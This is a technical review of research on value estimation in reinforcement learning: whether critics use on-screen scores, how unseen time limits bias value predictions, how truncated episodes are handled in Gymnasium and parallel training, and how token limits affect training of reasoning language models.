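Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, studied deep Q-networks, which were among the earliest deep agents for Atari games. They calculated how much a network's predicted value would change after a tiny change to each pixel. In several games the score was among the regions that affected the prediction, and they concluded that the networks based their estimates partly on it.

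Zahavy and colleagues were particularly concerned about Breakout, which has two identical screens of bricks worth 448 points each. Only the score distinguishes the start of the second screen from the start of the first. The best networks at the time scored around 450 points, about one screen's worth. Zahavy and colleagues suggested that networks might fail on the second screen because they had overfitted to the score pixels. They proposed training an agent without those pixels to find out, but did not run the experiment.

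The same paper contains another possible explanation for a score of about 450. The agent often got stuck with only a few bricks left, while the ball bounced in a fixed pattern without hitting them. An agent that struggles to clear the first screen gets little practice on the second, whether or not it uses the displayed score.

Using the score in Breakout isn't necessarily a mistake, either. Two boards with one brick left, one on the first screen and one on the second, can look identical apart from the score. Clearing the first screen leads to another 448 points, while clearing the second leads to no more. A critic without access to the score can't distinguish the two boards, a problem called state aliasing. A good critic should therefore be sensitive to the displayed score, at least near the end of a screen.

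Pixel gradients measure the effect of a tiny change in brightness, which may be very different from the effect of replacing one number on the screen with another.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, introduced a method that makes a larger change and treats the actor and critic separately. They blur a small patch of the frame and compare the critic's output before and after:

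saliency = ½ (V(original frame) − V(blurred frame))²

The saliency is 0.5 whether blurring the score lowers the output from 6 to 5 or raises it from 6 to 7. A bright patch over the score therefore shows that the critic is sensitive to that region, but not whether a higher score would raise or lower its prediction.

Using saliency maps, Greydanus and colleagues found that actors and critics were generally sensitive to very different parts of the screen. In Breakout, for instance, the critic's saliency shifted to one side of the brick wall once the agent began digging a tunnel there. But they had cropped the frames to the playing area, so the maps are limited evidence about whether networks use a displayed score.

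The most direct evidence of a critic using the displayed score comes from *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019). Mott, Zoran and colleagues applied this blurring method to a conventional Ms. Pac-Man agent, in which one network produced both the policy and the value. The policy output was sensitive mainly to the area around Pac-Man, whereas the value output was "mostly concerned with the score". This fits the policy-value asymmetry, because how much of the game is left affects the value far more than it affects the next move.

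Mott and colleagues compared this agent with one that had an attention mechanism, which forces the network to take in the image through a few narrow summaries. In the same game, the second agent's value output was sensitive mainly to the paths ahead of Pac-Man. But across most Atari games, the areas the attention mechanism selected included the player, enemies and the score, and Mott and colleagues describe the score as an important factor in calculating value.

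Another attention-based agent appeared to use more sensible cues. Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the policy and value outputs separate attention maps. In Ms. Pac-Man, the value map covered the whole screen at first and shrank as the cookies disappeared, while the predicted value fell. In Space Invaders the map followed the remaining invaders, and in Seaquest it followed the oxygen gauge. Itaya and colleagues do not mention the score when describing these maps.

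The number of remaining cookies also indicates progress, but it is a better cue than the score because the agent earns its remaining points by eating those cookies. The Ms. Pac-Man results suggest that whether a critic uses the score depends on the network's design as well as the game. However, these results are illustrations from selected frames, and neither paper reports how often the pattern occurred. Blurring the score, like Atrey and colleagues' jumping digits, creates an unfamiliar image, and some of the network's sensitivity may be a reaction to that.

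Researchers could have measured the effect on value more directly even then. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) compared the returns a deep Q-network predicted with those it obtained in the original and altered versions of Amidar. In the original game, the errors were small and roughly centred on zero. When they changed the enemies, paths or starting position, the network consistently overestimated the return, most of all where it played worst. In one example, marking one path segment as already covered cut the agent's reward to about a tenth.

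Two of the same researchers later took part in the Amidar score experiment. One of the two studies recorded values and the other altered the score, but neither combined these two necessary steps.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies have used these games but haven't repeated the earlier score experiments. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presented a saliency map for a strong Pong agent whose policy tracks both the opponent and the scoreboard. They then trained standard deep Q-networks on that agent's games with the left and upper parts of the screen hidden, and the networks failed to learn an effective policy. The mask covered the opponent as well as the score, and the opponent's position determines which shots are hard to return, so the failure can't be attributed to the missing score.

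*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) tracks how saliency shifts between objects during training, for four learning algorithms. Its Breakout test includes changing the colour of the score display together with the wall above it. The number displayed stays the same, so this tests whether an agent can cope with a different appearance more than whether it uses the score to track progress. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports how trained agents perform in modified Atari games without further training. Most of the changes simplify the game or alter features such as colour that should not affect play. The outcome measured is again the game score, not the predicted value.

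The closest available experiment used a different game and a different cue. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) studied a PPO agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health changes. In the plotted episode, the critic's output started high and fell to nearly zero as the agent completed achievements.

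The agent had no memory, so Naderi and colleagues suspected that the critic was using the inventory as a record of progress. They took pairs of observations from early and late in the game, swapped the inventories and left everything else unchanged. If the critic used the inventory in this way, both of these should hold:

V(early scene, late inventory) < V(early scene, early inventory)

V(late scene, late inventory) < V(late scene, early inventory)

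Both comparisons held in 89.1% of the pairs. If the inventory had no consistent effect, the figure would be between 25% and 50%, depending on how closely the two comparisons were related. Unlike the saliency maps, this test used realistic values for the cue and showed the direction of the effect, with more items generally lowering the predicted return.

An inventory, unlike a displayed score, affects what the agent can do. For example, the agent needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. The critic's values also reflected this requirement. In 95.6% of the cases tested, the critic gave a higher value to a scene with both a diamond and an iron pickaxe than to the same scene with either or both missing. A lower prediction for a full inventory isn't necessarily an error, since an agent that already has a pickaxe has normally collected the reward for making one. The agent also received its observations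 as symbols instead of images, so its network never had to learn to recognise digits on a screen.

Evidence about how the displayed score affects value outputs comes mainly from the sensitivity maps of Zahavy, Mott and their colleagues. The maps make it likely that some critics used the score, but they don't show how much a different score would have changed the prediction, or in which direction. None of these experiments replaced the score with another plausible number and recorded the critic's response. There is even less evidence for on-screen timers, because the Sonic experiments examined saliency and reward but didn't measure predicted value separately.

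## How does an unseen time limit distort value estimates?

A time limit that is missing from a critic's input can still distort its predictions, because it changes the rewards the critic learns from. The size and direction of the error depend on whether the task really ends at the limit and whether training uses full returns or bootstrapping.

### Value as a function of the time left

Suppose every episode ends after T steps and the agent is now at step t. Pardo and colleagues write the value as a function of both the state s and the remaining time, T − t:

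V(s, T − t) = E[rewards from now to step T, discounted | s, π]

The bootstrapped target then has two cases:

target = r, if the episode ends on this step

target = r + γV(next state, T − t − 1), otherwise

The target is the usual one, except that the critic evaluates the next state with one less time step remaining. Pardo and colleagues compare this to a stack of T copies of the environment, one for each time step, where every action moves the agent to the next copy.

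A very simple task shows how the numbers work. The agent receives the same observation at every step, along with a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.99 and the limit is 100 steps. With one step left, the value is 1. With two left it is 1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99, and with three left it is 1 + 0.99 × 1.99 = 2.97. With k steps left, the sum is

V(k) = 1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99ᵏ⁻¹ = 100(1 − 0.99ᵏ)

The true value is therefore 100(1 − 0.366) = 63.4 at the start of the episode, 39.5 halfway through and 1.0 on the last step.

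If the task had no limit, there would be no last step to work back from, and the value would be the same at every step. It would satisfy V = 1 + 0.99V, which gives V = 100. *A sojourn-based approach to semi-Markov Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the same contrast in general terms. With a deadline, the value equation is a recursion that runs backwards in time, and without one it is a fixed-point problem, in which the unknown value appears on both sides.

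Working backwards from a deadline was standard in optimal control long before deep reinforcement learning. Harada brought the idea to learning agents in *Reinforcement Learning with Time* (1997). Harada noted that ordinary algorithms can handle a deadline if time is part of the state, but argued that this is inefficient because it ignores what is already known about how time passes. Pardo and colleagues credit Harada as the first in reinforcement learning to show that time matters in such problems, but say that later researchers and the designers of popular benchmarks largely overlooked it.

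### One output for a hundred different values

A critic that receives only the unchanging observation must give the same output at all 100 steps. If it trains on full returns, its targets are the 100 true values from 63.4 down to 1.0, and the output with the smallest squared error is their mean:

V = 100 − (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁰⁰) = 100 − 62.8 = 37.2

If it trains by one-step bootstrapping, the target is 1 + 0.99V on 99 of the 100 steps. On the last step it is just 1, because the standard algorithm, as the textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* sets it out, fixes the value of a terminal state at zero. Training pulls the output towards both targets, and it settles where it equals their average:

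V = (99/100)(1 + 0.99V) + (1/100)(1) = 1 + 0.9801V

V = 1/0.0199 = 50.3

Pardo and colleagues call the result of such conflicting updates "an inaccurate average". The table compares the two flat estimates with the true value when the task really ends at step 100.

| Steps left | True value | Error of 37.2 (full returns) | Error of 50.3 (bootstrapping) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4 | −26.2 | −13.1 |
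| 50 | 39.5 | −2.3 | +10.8 |
| 10 | 9.6 | +27.7 | +40.7 |
| 1 | 1.0 | +36.2 | +49.3 |

The two methods give different estimates because they optimize slightly different criteria. Lecture slides by Machado quote the general rule that, when training runs repeatedly over a fixed set of data, full returns give the estimates with the smallest squared error on that data. One-step bootstrapping instead gives the values that would be exactly right if the best-fitting Markov model were true. In a Markov model, the future depends only on the current observation.

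In this example, the best-fitting model is a process with a 1% chance of stopping at every step. Such a process has an average of 100 steps left, including the current one, however long it has already run. The real episodes have an average of 50.5 steps left. Bootstrapping therefore gives a higher estimate than full returns do, and its typical (root-mean-square) error is 22.3, compared with 18.1 for full returns.

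PPO, the method used in most of these experiments, usually blends the two kinds of target. With λ = 0.95, a common setting for the blend, the same calculation gives a flat estimate of about 46.0.

If the limit is only a convenience for training, the correct value is 100 at every step and all these estimates are too low. The correct curve would also be flat, so an observer can't identify the problem from the curve's shape alone.

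### Leaked value and forgotten reward

A value function that doesn't take the remaining time as an input can be wrong in two ways. If the deadline is real, bootstrapping can pass value back to states from which the agent can no longer reach the reward in time, so the estimate is too high. The estimate is too low if the deadline is artificial and the cut-off is treated as a true ending, because this leaves out reward that would have come later.

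Both errors occur in Pardo and colleagues' Two-Goal Gridworld. The agent starts in a random cell and can move in four directions or stay where it is. It receives a reward of 50 for reaching the top-right corner, 20 for reaching the bottom-left corner, −1 for each move and 0 for staying. An episode ends when the agent reaches a goal or after three steps. The agent learns a table of values by Q-learning from random actions, with γ = 0.99.

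The cells next to the goals have learned values of 49 and 19, because the final move costs 1 and ends the episode however much time is left. From any other cell, the agent may have one, two or three steps left. A move costs 1 in all three cases, but only in two of them does the episode continue, so that the target includes the value of the next cell. Pardo and colleagues therefore give the learned value as

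V(s) = ⅔(−1 + 0.99 × V(best neighbour)) + ⅓(−1) = −1 + 0.66 × V(best neighbour)

Two steps from the 50-point goal, this gives −1 + 0.66 × 49 = 31.3. Three steps away, it gives −1 + 0.66 × 31.3 = 19.7. The next table continues the calculation and also lists the true values for cells where the other goal is too far away to matter.

| Steps to the 50-point goal | Learned value, without the time | True value with three steps left | True value with no limit |
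|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| 2 | 31.3 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 19.7 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 0 | 44.6 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 0 | 43.1 |

From four steps away, the agent cannot reach the goal before the episode ends, so the best it can do is stay still and earn 0, yet the learned value is 12.0. The neighbouring cell has a positive value because the agent can reach the goal from there if it has three steps left. Bootstrapping passes part of that value back to the farther cell, even though an agent that arrives from the farther cell has at most two steps left.

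The same estimate of 12.0 is far too low if the three-step limit exists only for training, because the cell's true value would then be 44.6. The learned value falls by about a third with each step away from the goal, although the movement penalty and the discount should reduce it only slightly.

Both errors affect the agent's behaviour. It always heads for the closest goal, even when it can't get there in time, and so incurs penalties for pointless moves. It also makes choices that would be poor if the task had no limit. Suppose a cell is one step from the 20-point goal and four steps from the 50-point goal. The agent learns a value of 19 for going to the nearer goal and 12.0 for the farther one, so it chooses the nearer. Without a limit, the farther goal would be the better choice, with a value of 44.6 against 19. When Pardo and colleagues kept bootstrapping at the time limit, the agent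 learned to go for the 50-point goal from every cell.

The agent doesn't need a clock to play the three-step version well. It could go to a goal within three steps of its starting cell, or stay still if there is none. An agent following this rule would never be three steps from its goal with only two steps left. The missing clock distorts the value estimates during training, when random actions produce many such combinations of distance and remaining time, and the table averages over them.

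### Full returns stop the leak but not the averaging

An agent that learns from full returns avoids this kind of leak. Every episode that passes through a cell four steps from the goal with at most three steps left ends without the 50 points, so the observed returns and their average are never above 0.

State aliasing remains because the agent still can't tell early steps from late ones. Pardo and colleagues show this with their Last Moment problem. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and it receives a reward of -1 on every later step there. The best plan is to stay in A until the final step and then jump, for a total reward of 1.

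A jump with k steps left earns 1 and then loses k − 1, for a total of 2 − k without discounting. If the limit is two steps, jumping earns 0 on the first step and 1 on the second. An agent without a clock can only choose one probability p of jumping whenever it is in A, so its expected return is

p × 0 + (1 − p) × p × 1 = p(1 − p)

The best choice is p = ½, which earns 0.25 on average. With a limit of three steps, a jump on the first step loses 1, a jump on the second earns 0 and a jump on the third earns 1. The expected return is −p + p(1 − p)², which is negative for every p above zero, so the agent should never jump, and the same is true for longer limits. A time-aware agent can earn 1 in all these cases.

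Full returns can't solve this problem. In the two-step version with p = ½, the agent jumps on the first step in half of the episodes and on the second step in a quarter of them. The average return after a jump is therefore

(0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 1)/0.75 = ⅓

The individual returns are correct records of what followed, but their average is wrong for both situations. More data would not fix this error, because the estimate would only settle closer to ⅓.

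### Why old experience goes stale

To an agent without a clock, a time-out looks like a random event that can end the episode from any state. But the apparent chance of a time-out in a given state depends on how the agent behaves. Pardo and colleagues consider an agent that stays in its starting state for the whole episode. One of its T steps there ends in a time-out, so the apparent chance is 1/T. If the agent always leaves the starting state immediately, it never experiences a time-out there and the apparent chance is zero. In *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons*, Borrell, Richter and Schuette make the related point that random stopping times typically depend on the policy and therefore affect the formulas for improving it.

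The constant-reward task gives a sense of how much this can matter. If a fraction q of the updates for an observation are time-outs, one-step bootstrapping settles at

V = 1/(1 − 0.99(1 − q))

The estimate is 9.2 when q is 10%, 50.3 when it is 1% and 100 when it is zero. A change in the agent's route could therefore greatly change the estimate for a place, even if the place and the rewards available there stay the same.

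A value function must change as the policy changes. Q-learning can normally still reuse old experience, because the reward and next state that follow an action don't depend on why the agent chose it. This assumption fails when time-outs are unseen. A replay buffer may contain many time-outs at places where the current agent would never run out of time, and Pardo and colleagues argue that these stored experiences become obsolete as the agent's behaviour changes.

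One experiment repeated a test from an early version of *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay* (Zhang and Sutton, 2017). A Q-learning agent had to find its way through a gridworld within 200 steps, receiving a reward of -1 at every step. Performance declined quickly as the replay buffer grew. Continuing to bootstrap at time-outs made learning much faster and almost removed the effect of buffer size.

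Stale time-outs are probably only one of the reasons large buffers slow down learning. Zhang and Sutton revised their experiment after Pardo and colleagues pointed out the problem with time-outs. They raised the gridworld's limit to 5,000 steps, so time-outs were rare, and bootstrapped past any that occurred. An agent with a table of values still learned more slowly as its buffer grew from 100 to 100,000 experiences.

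Zhang and Sutton attribute this to delay, since with a large buffer an important new experience may take a long time to influence the agent. If the buffer holds m experiences and the agent replays one at random per step, the chance of replaying a new experience within k steps is 1 − (1 − 1/m)ᵏ. For k = 100, that is 63% with a buffer of 100 and 0.1% with a buffer of 100,000.

### What trained networks learned

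InvertedPendulum closely resembles the constant-reward task. The agent pushes a cart left and right to balance a pole on top of it. The Farama Foundation's *Inverted Pendulum* lists a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays upright and a default limit of 1,000 steps. The agent observes the cart's position, the pole's angle and their velocities. Once it can balance the pole, it can infer little from these numbers about how much time is left.

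Pardo and colleagues trained PPO agents on this task with and without the remaining time as an extra input. Their training software treated the time limit as a real ending. The time-aware critic quickly learned that the expected return declines over the episode, along an exponential curve at γ = 0.99 and a straight line at γ = 1. The standard critic, which did not receive the remaining time, slowly learned a constant value.

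For an agent that never drops the pole, the earlier formulas give a constant value of about 90 or 91 at γ = 0.99. The true value stays above 90 for roughly the first 770 steps, then falls to 1. A constant estimate would therefore be fairly accurate for most of the episode but up to about 90 too high near the end.

A constant value estimate is much less accurate at γ = 1 than at γ = 0.99. The true value falls steadily from 1,000 to 1, and the constant that best fits the full returns is 500.5. The standard deviation of these targets is 289, up from 20 at γ = 0.99. One-step bootstrapping would settle at 1,000, which is correct only on the first step.

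Pardo and colleagues ran the same comparison on nine simulated control tasks, with ten random seeds each. At γ = 0.99, the standard agent often performed about as well as the time-aware one at first but then stopped improving, for example in the walking tasks Walker2d and Humanoid. They explain that better agents fall less often, so they reach the time limit more often and get more inconsistent returns for similar-looking states. The distortion can therefore get worse as the agent improves.

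At γ = 1, the standard agent's performance often collapsed. Pardo and colleagues attribute this mainly to the larger conflicts between undiscounted returns. In Hopper, the one-legged robot task, the standard agent learned to stay in place and collect the reward for remaining upright. The comparison doesn't separate damage to the critic from damage to the policy, because the time-aware policy could also use the clock to choose actions.

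*Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods* (2019) describes algorithms that learn a separate value function for each number of steps ahead. The estimate for ten steps uses the estimate for nine, and so on, so no estimate feeds back into its own target. Such feedback is a possible source of instability, and a critic without a clock has it, as the V on both sides of the earlier equations shows.

Another of Pardo and colleagues' tasks, Queue of Cars, shows why the right action can depend on the time remaining. A driver in a slow queue must reach an exit nine slots away before time runs out. Staying in the queue gives a 50% chance of advancing one slot at each step. Overtaking gives an 80% chance of advancing but a 10% chance of a crash, which ends the episode. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit.

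Consider a driver one slot from the exit, without discounting. With one step left, overtaking succeeds 80% of the time and waiting only 50%. With two steps left, it is slightly better to wait first and overtake only if necessary:

wait first: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90

overtake first: 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88

The time-aware PPO agent learned to decide whether to overtake based on both its position and the time left. Agents that could not see the time left could base this decision only on position, and they learned different suboptimal mixtures of actions depending on the random seed.

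### When the error is small

Many agents perform reasonably well without a clock, and Pardo and colleagues suggest several reasons. One is that time-outs may be rare, as in their example of Atari games, where agents hardly ever reach the five-minute limit. If most episodes end because of events in the task itself, the few time-outs have little influence on the average target.

Strong discounting also helps, because rewards beyond the limit then count for very little. Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, derive a bound on the error from ignoring them. If no reward is larger than r_max in size, cutting off the return after k more steps changes it by at most

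r_max × γᵏ/(1 − γ)

For a constant reward of 1, the missing amount is exactly this large. To keep it below 1% of the unlimited value, an episode must have at least 44 steps left at γ = 0.9, 459 at γ = 0.99 and 4,603 at γ = 0.999. A 1,000-step limit may therefore be harmless for most of an episode at γ = 0.9 but affect all of it at γ = 0.999. The table shows how the limit affects the flat estimates in the 100-step task.

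| Discount factor | True value at the first step | Flat estimate, full returns | Flat estimate, bootstrapping | Value with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 63.4 | 37.2 | 50.3 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 50.5 | 100 | Infinite |

Discounting limits the number of steps affected, but the estimates for the final steps are still inaccurate. Even at γ = 0.9, the estimate on the last step is wrong by about 8 if the task really ends there.

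The error can also be small if the observations reveal the time, as distance does for a robot running at a steady speed, or if a network with memory counts steps. The same is true if the agent rarely meets the same state with different amounts of time left. In each case, the critic can learn the correct decline in value without an explicit timer.

An earlier version of the paper by Pardo and colleagues gives one more reason, which applies only to behaviour. A missing clock may change the estimated values without changing how the actions rank. For example, if the constant-reward task had a second action with the same effects, both actions would be equally good at every step, whether the critic's output was 37.2, 50.3 or 100. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that the value estimates are accurate.

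## How should training treat an episode that was cut off?

The right treatment depends on whether the deployed task also ends at the limit. If it does, Pardo and colleagues treat the limit as a real ending and add the remaining time to the agent's input. If the limit exists only in training, they still bootstrap from the last state, a method they call partial-episode bootstrapping.

The choice determines what the critic's output means. In the earlier 100-step task with a constant reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, a time-aware critic should output the discounted reward remaining before the deadline, which falls from 63.4 at the first step to 1 at the last. With partial-episode bootstrapping, the critic should output 100 throughout, which is the discounted reward the agent would collect if it followed the same policy forever, even though no training episode lasts more than 100 steps.

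The choice also affects behaviour. *Gymnasium* (2024), the paper introducing the software interface of that name, gives the example of a race. If the episode ends with a truncation signal, training encourages the agent to drive as though the race would continue.

### The error on the last step

Suppose the critic already outputs the correct unlimited value of 100, and the simulator stops the episode after a reward of 1. The error is the target minus the critic's output:

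limit treated as terminal: 1 − 100 = −99

bootstrapping at the limit: (1 + 0.99 × 100) − 100 = 0

Treating the time limit as terminal lowers an estimate that was already correct. If the reward were −1 at every step instead, the correct value would be −100 and the error would be +99, so running out of time would look like an improvement.

Generalised advantage estimation, which PPO normally uses to blend short and long targets, spreads this error to earlier steps. If δ is the one-step error, the advantage estimate at step t is

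Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the final error is multiplied by 0.9405 for each step back. The table assumes all other one-step errors are zero.

| Steps before the cut-off | Error in the advantage |
|---|---|
| 0 | −99.0 |
| 10 | −53.6 |
| 20 | −29.0 |
| 50 | −4.6 |
| 100 | −0.2 |

In the 100-step task, the critic would soon drop from 100 and settle at about 46, where the one-step error is −45 on the last step and +0.54 on all the others. The estimated advantages would then be negative for roughly the last 30 steps and positive for the first 70, even though every action was equally good. If late states look different from early ones, the policy may learn to avoid whatever it usually does late in an episode.

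### Short training episodes for long tasks

Pardo and colleagues tested partial-episode bootstrapping on the simulated robot tasks Hopper and Walker2d. They trained PPO agents in episodes of 300 steps and tested them in episodes of up to a million steps. Agents that bootstrapped at the time limit clearly outperformed standard PPO agents, including those trained with the default limit of 1,000 steps. One Hopper agent, trained on episodes of only 200 steps, kept hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

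That example is better evidence of endurance than the plotted scores, which are discounted sums of reward. At γ = 0.99, rewards beyond the first few hundred steps barely count, so a robot that fell after 1,000 steps would score almost the same as one that never fell. But the paper doesn't report how many agents lasted the full million steps.

Another task designed for the same paper has no natural ending. The agent controls a ball and must push a cube to a target with it. Each time it succeeds, it gets a reward of 1 and the target moves to a new random position. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, while test episodes lasted 1,000. The agent trained with partial-episode bootstrapping reached far more targets than standard PPO. One likely reason is that a standard agent rarely has time for a second target in training, so its critic learns to predict little reward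 after the first. With bootstrapping and a discount factor of 0.99, a second target 50 steps later adds 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, to the value.

In the earlier replay-buffer experiment, where every step had a reward of −1, the errors went in the opposite direction. If training treated a time-out as terminal, the target for the last step was −1, the same as for a step that reached the goal, so any cell where time ran out looked as good as one next to the goal. A large buffer keeps these false goals for longer, which may be why bootstrapping at time-outs helped so much. The results were averaged over 30 random seeds.

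### When bootstrapping is unreliable

Partial-episode bootstrapping replaces the missing rewards with the critic's own estimate. If k steps remain before the cut-off, the value is

V(s) = E[discounted rewards over the next k steps + γᵏV(last state)]

With γ = 0.99, the estimate for the last state has a weight of 0.05 at the start of a 300-step episode and 0.61 at the start of a 50-step episode, so errors in that estimate matter much more when episodes are short. Pardo and colleagues warn that the method needs reliable predictions, which may be impossible if every episode starts in the same place and stops before reaching much of the environment. They recommend varying the starting states.

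Kernbach and colleagues avoid relying on the critic by running episodes past the nominal limit until the missing reward is too small to matter, according to the bound given earlier. For rewards of at most 1 and an allowed error of 1, this takes 459 extra steps at γ = 0.99 and 6,905 at γ = 0.999. The method is therefore practical when discounting is strong and simulation takes little compute, but less so when γ is close to 1.

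The distinction also matters when something other than a clock stops the episode. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert supervises a robot and can trigger an emergency stop. The researchers fine-tuned the robot's policy, marking each stop as a termination and setting the added reward for fine-tuning to zero. The policy still learned to avoid interventions, because a stop prevented it from collecting any other reward. Its success rate collapsed. The researchers therefore treat a stop as a truncation, so the episode ends but the critic's update still uses the next state.

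### Why Gym dropped its "done" flag

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bootstrapping at time limits but not at real endings as standard practice for algorithms that learn from stored experience. Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, made this easy to get wrong because it used a single "done" signal for both. On 21 July 2022, the Farama Foundation checked the top four tutorials in a Google search for "DQN tutorial" and found that only one handled truncation correctly.

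Gym did report time-outs, but in a separate dictionary of extra information that many users didn't know about. Version 0.26 replaced "done" with two signals, "terminated" and "truncated". The critic's target then becomes

target = r + γ × (1 − terminated) × V(next state)

The developers considered hiding the extra information inside "done", or returning a discount factor as Google's TensorFlow Agents library does. They rejected both partly because old code would have kept running without an error, so its maintainers would have had no reason to correct it.

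Having separate signals doesn't determine whether a limit is part of the task. When a deadline is part of the task, the foundation provides a wrapper, an add-on to the environment, that puts the current time step in the observation. An episode that ends because a robot left the permitted area may count as truncated if the boundary is a physical restriction rather than part of the task.

### The next observation may belong to another episode

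Even code that distinguishes the two signals can bootstrap from the wrong state. Training usually runs many copies of an environment at once, and the software resets each copy automatically when its episode ends. *Deep Dive* (Towers, 2025) describes two ways Gymnasium does this.

In same-step mode, the environment resets immediately and returns the first observation of the new episode. The last observation of the old episode is stored in "final_obs". Suppose a robot times out in a state worth 90, and the new episode starts in a state worth 20. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 90 = 90.1. Code that uses the returned observation computes 1 + 0.99 × 20 = 20.8 instead. The mistake is easy to miss in tasks where all states have similar values.

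In Gymnasium 1.1, some wrappers that transform observations don't support same-step mode because they would leave "final_obs" untransformed, and a critic trained on rescaled observations would then have to evaluate a raw one.

In next-step mode, the default, the environment returns the real last observation. According to the Farama Foundation, it then ignores the agent's next action and returns the first observation of the new episode with a reward of zero. Training has to leave out this extra step because it isn't a real step of the task. Otherwise the critic learns that the last state leads to a fresh start, with a target of 0.99 × V(start). After a time-out, that wrong estimate would also feed into the target for the last real step.

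*The Value of Autoresetting*, a post on the blog pseudo-rnd-thoughts, points out that the advantage calculation must not carry errors from the new episode back into the old one. The running sum therefore has to restart after both terminations and truncations, even though only truncations bootstrap. *rl-triton* (2026), which describes a library of fast routines for these calculations, follows the same rules and also covers batches that end partway through an episode.

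| What happens at the step | Value of the next state | Later errors in the batch |
|---|---|---|
| The task ends | Zero | Excluded |
| A limit cuts the episode off | Critic's estimate for the real last observation | Excluded |
| The batch ends but the episode continues | Critic's estimate for the next observation | None exist |

### Measured effects in simulated robots

The clearest measurement comes from Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), who trained thousands of simulated four-legged robots at once in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An episode could last up to 20 seconds, or 1,000 steps, but each robot took only 24 steps between updates in the main training run, so time-outs could happen anywhere in a batch. The critic had no information about time, so it could learn to predict falls but not time-outs.

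Bootstrapping at time-outs raised total reward by about 10% to 20% on both flat and rough ground and greatly reduced the critic's training loss. The lower loss doesn't by itself show that the critic's predictions were accurate, because bootstrapped targets contain the critic's own output. The higher reward suggests that the change did more than make the targets easier to match.

For *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents across five simulated control tasks while varying over 50 design choices. Special handling of time limits made no apparent difference. They attribute this to the high limit of 1,000 steps.

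The length of the limit can't be the whole explanation, because Rudin and colleagues also used 1,000 steps. The amount of training may matter more. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained each agent for one or two million steps and averaged its performance over the whole run, including the early stages when many agents would have fallen before reaching the limit. Rudin and colleagues trained their final walking policy for about 147 million steps. Measuring how often agents timed out would help test this explanation, but neither study did so.

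Resetting many environments together causes another problem, which correct bootstrapping doesn't solve. Bharthulwar, Tao and Su (2025), in *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, consider environments that all start at the same time and run to the same limit. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps and each batch covers 25, the first batch contains only the first 25 steps of every episode, the next only steps 26 to 50, and so on. The agent doesn't see the start of an episode again until 40 updates later, and by then it may have forgotten what it learned there.

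Their solution is to start the environments at different points in the episode, so that every batch includes early, middle and late steps. In a simple test environment, standard PPO got worse as episodes grew longer, while PPO with staggered starts still performed well. Staggering also improved learning speed and final performance in more complex robotics tasks. Without staggering, the accuracy of a critic's value estimate could depend on which part of the episode it was trained on last.

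### When a language model runs out of tokens

The same choice arises when researchers use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason. Each response is an episode, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. A program typically gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Researchers also limit the number of tokens to save computation, so a response that reaches the limit before giving an answer normally scores 0, even if it would have gone on to give the correct one.

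Many of these methods have no critic. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline for each one. The evidence on token limits is therefore mostly about how the policy changes, not about value predictions.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, show that scoring unfinished responses as failures rewards two different improvements:

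expected reward = probability of finishing × accuracy of finished responses

For example, a model that finishes 60% of its responses and gets half of those right earns 0.30 on average. If it learns to finish 90% but gets only 45% of those right, it earns 0.41. Something similar happened in their training run with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, which initially cut off about 40% of responses. Over the first 100 updates, overall accuracy rose because more responses finished, while the accuracy of finished responses fell sharply.

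Some researchers use this pressure to make responses shorter. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) describes this as a simple and effective baseline, but says it affects hard problems most. More than 75% of responses to problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% for the easier MATH500 test. The pressure can also be a side effect. In *PAEC* (2026), a limit of 3,072 tokens cut off about a tenth of responses at first, and fewer as the model adapted.

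### Ignoring unfinished responses

An alternative is masking, which stops unfinished responses from directly changing the policy. He et al. compared two versions of masking against the usual penalty. The table shows how the three methods differ for a group of eight responses, of which three are correct, two are wrong and three hit the limit. Each value is the reward minus the average, without GRPO's final rescaling.

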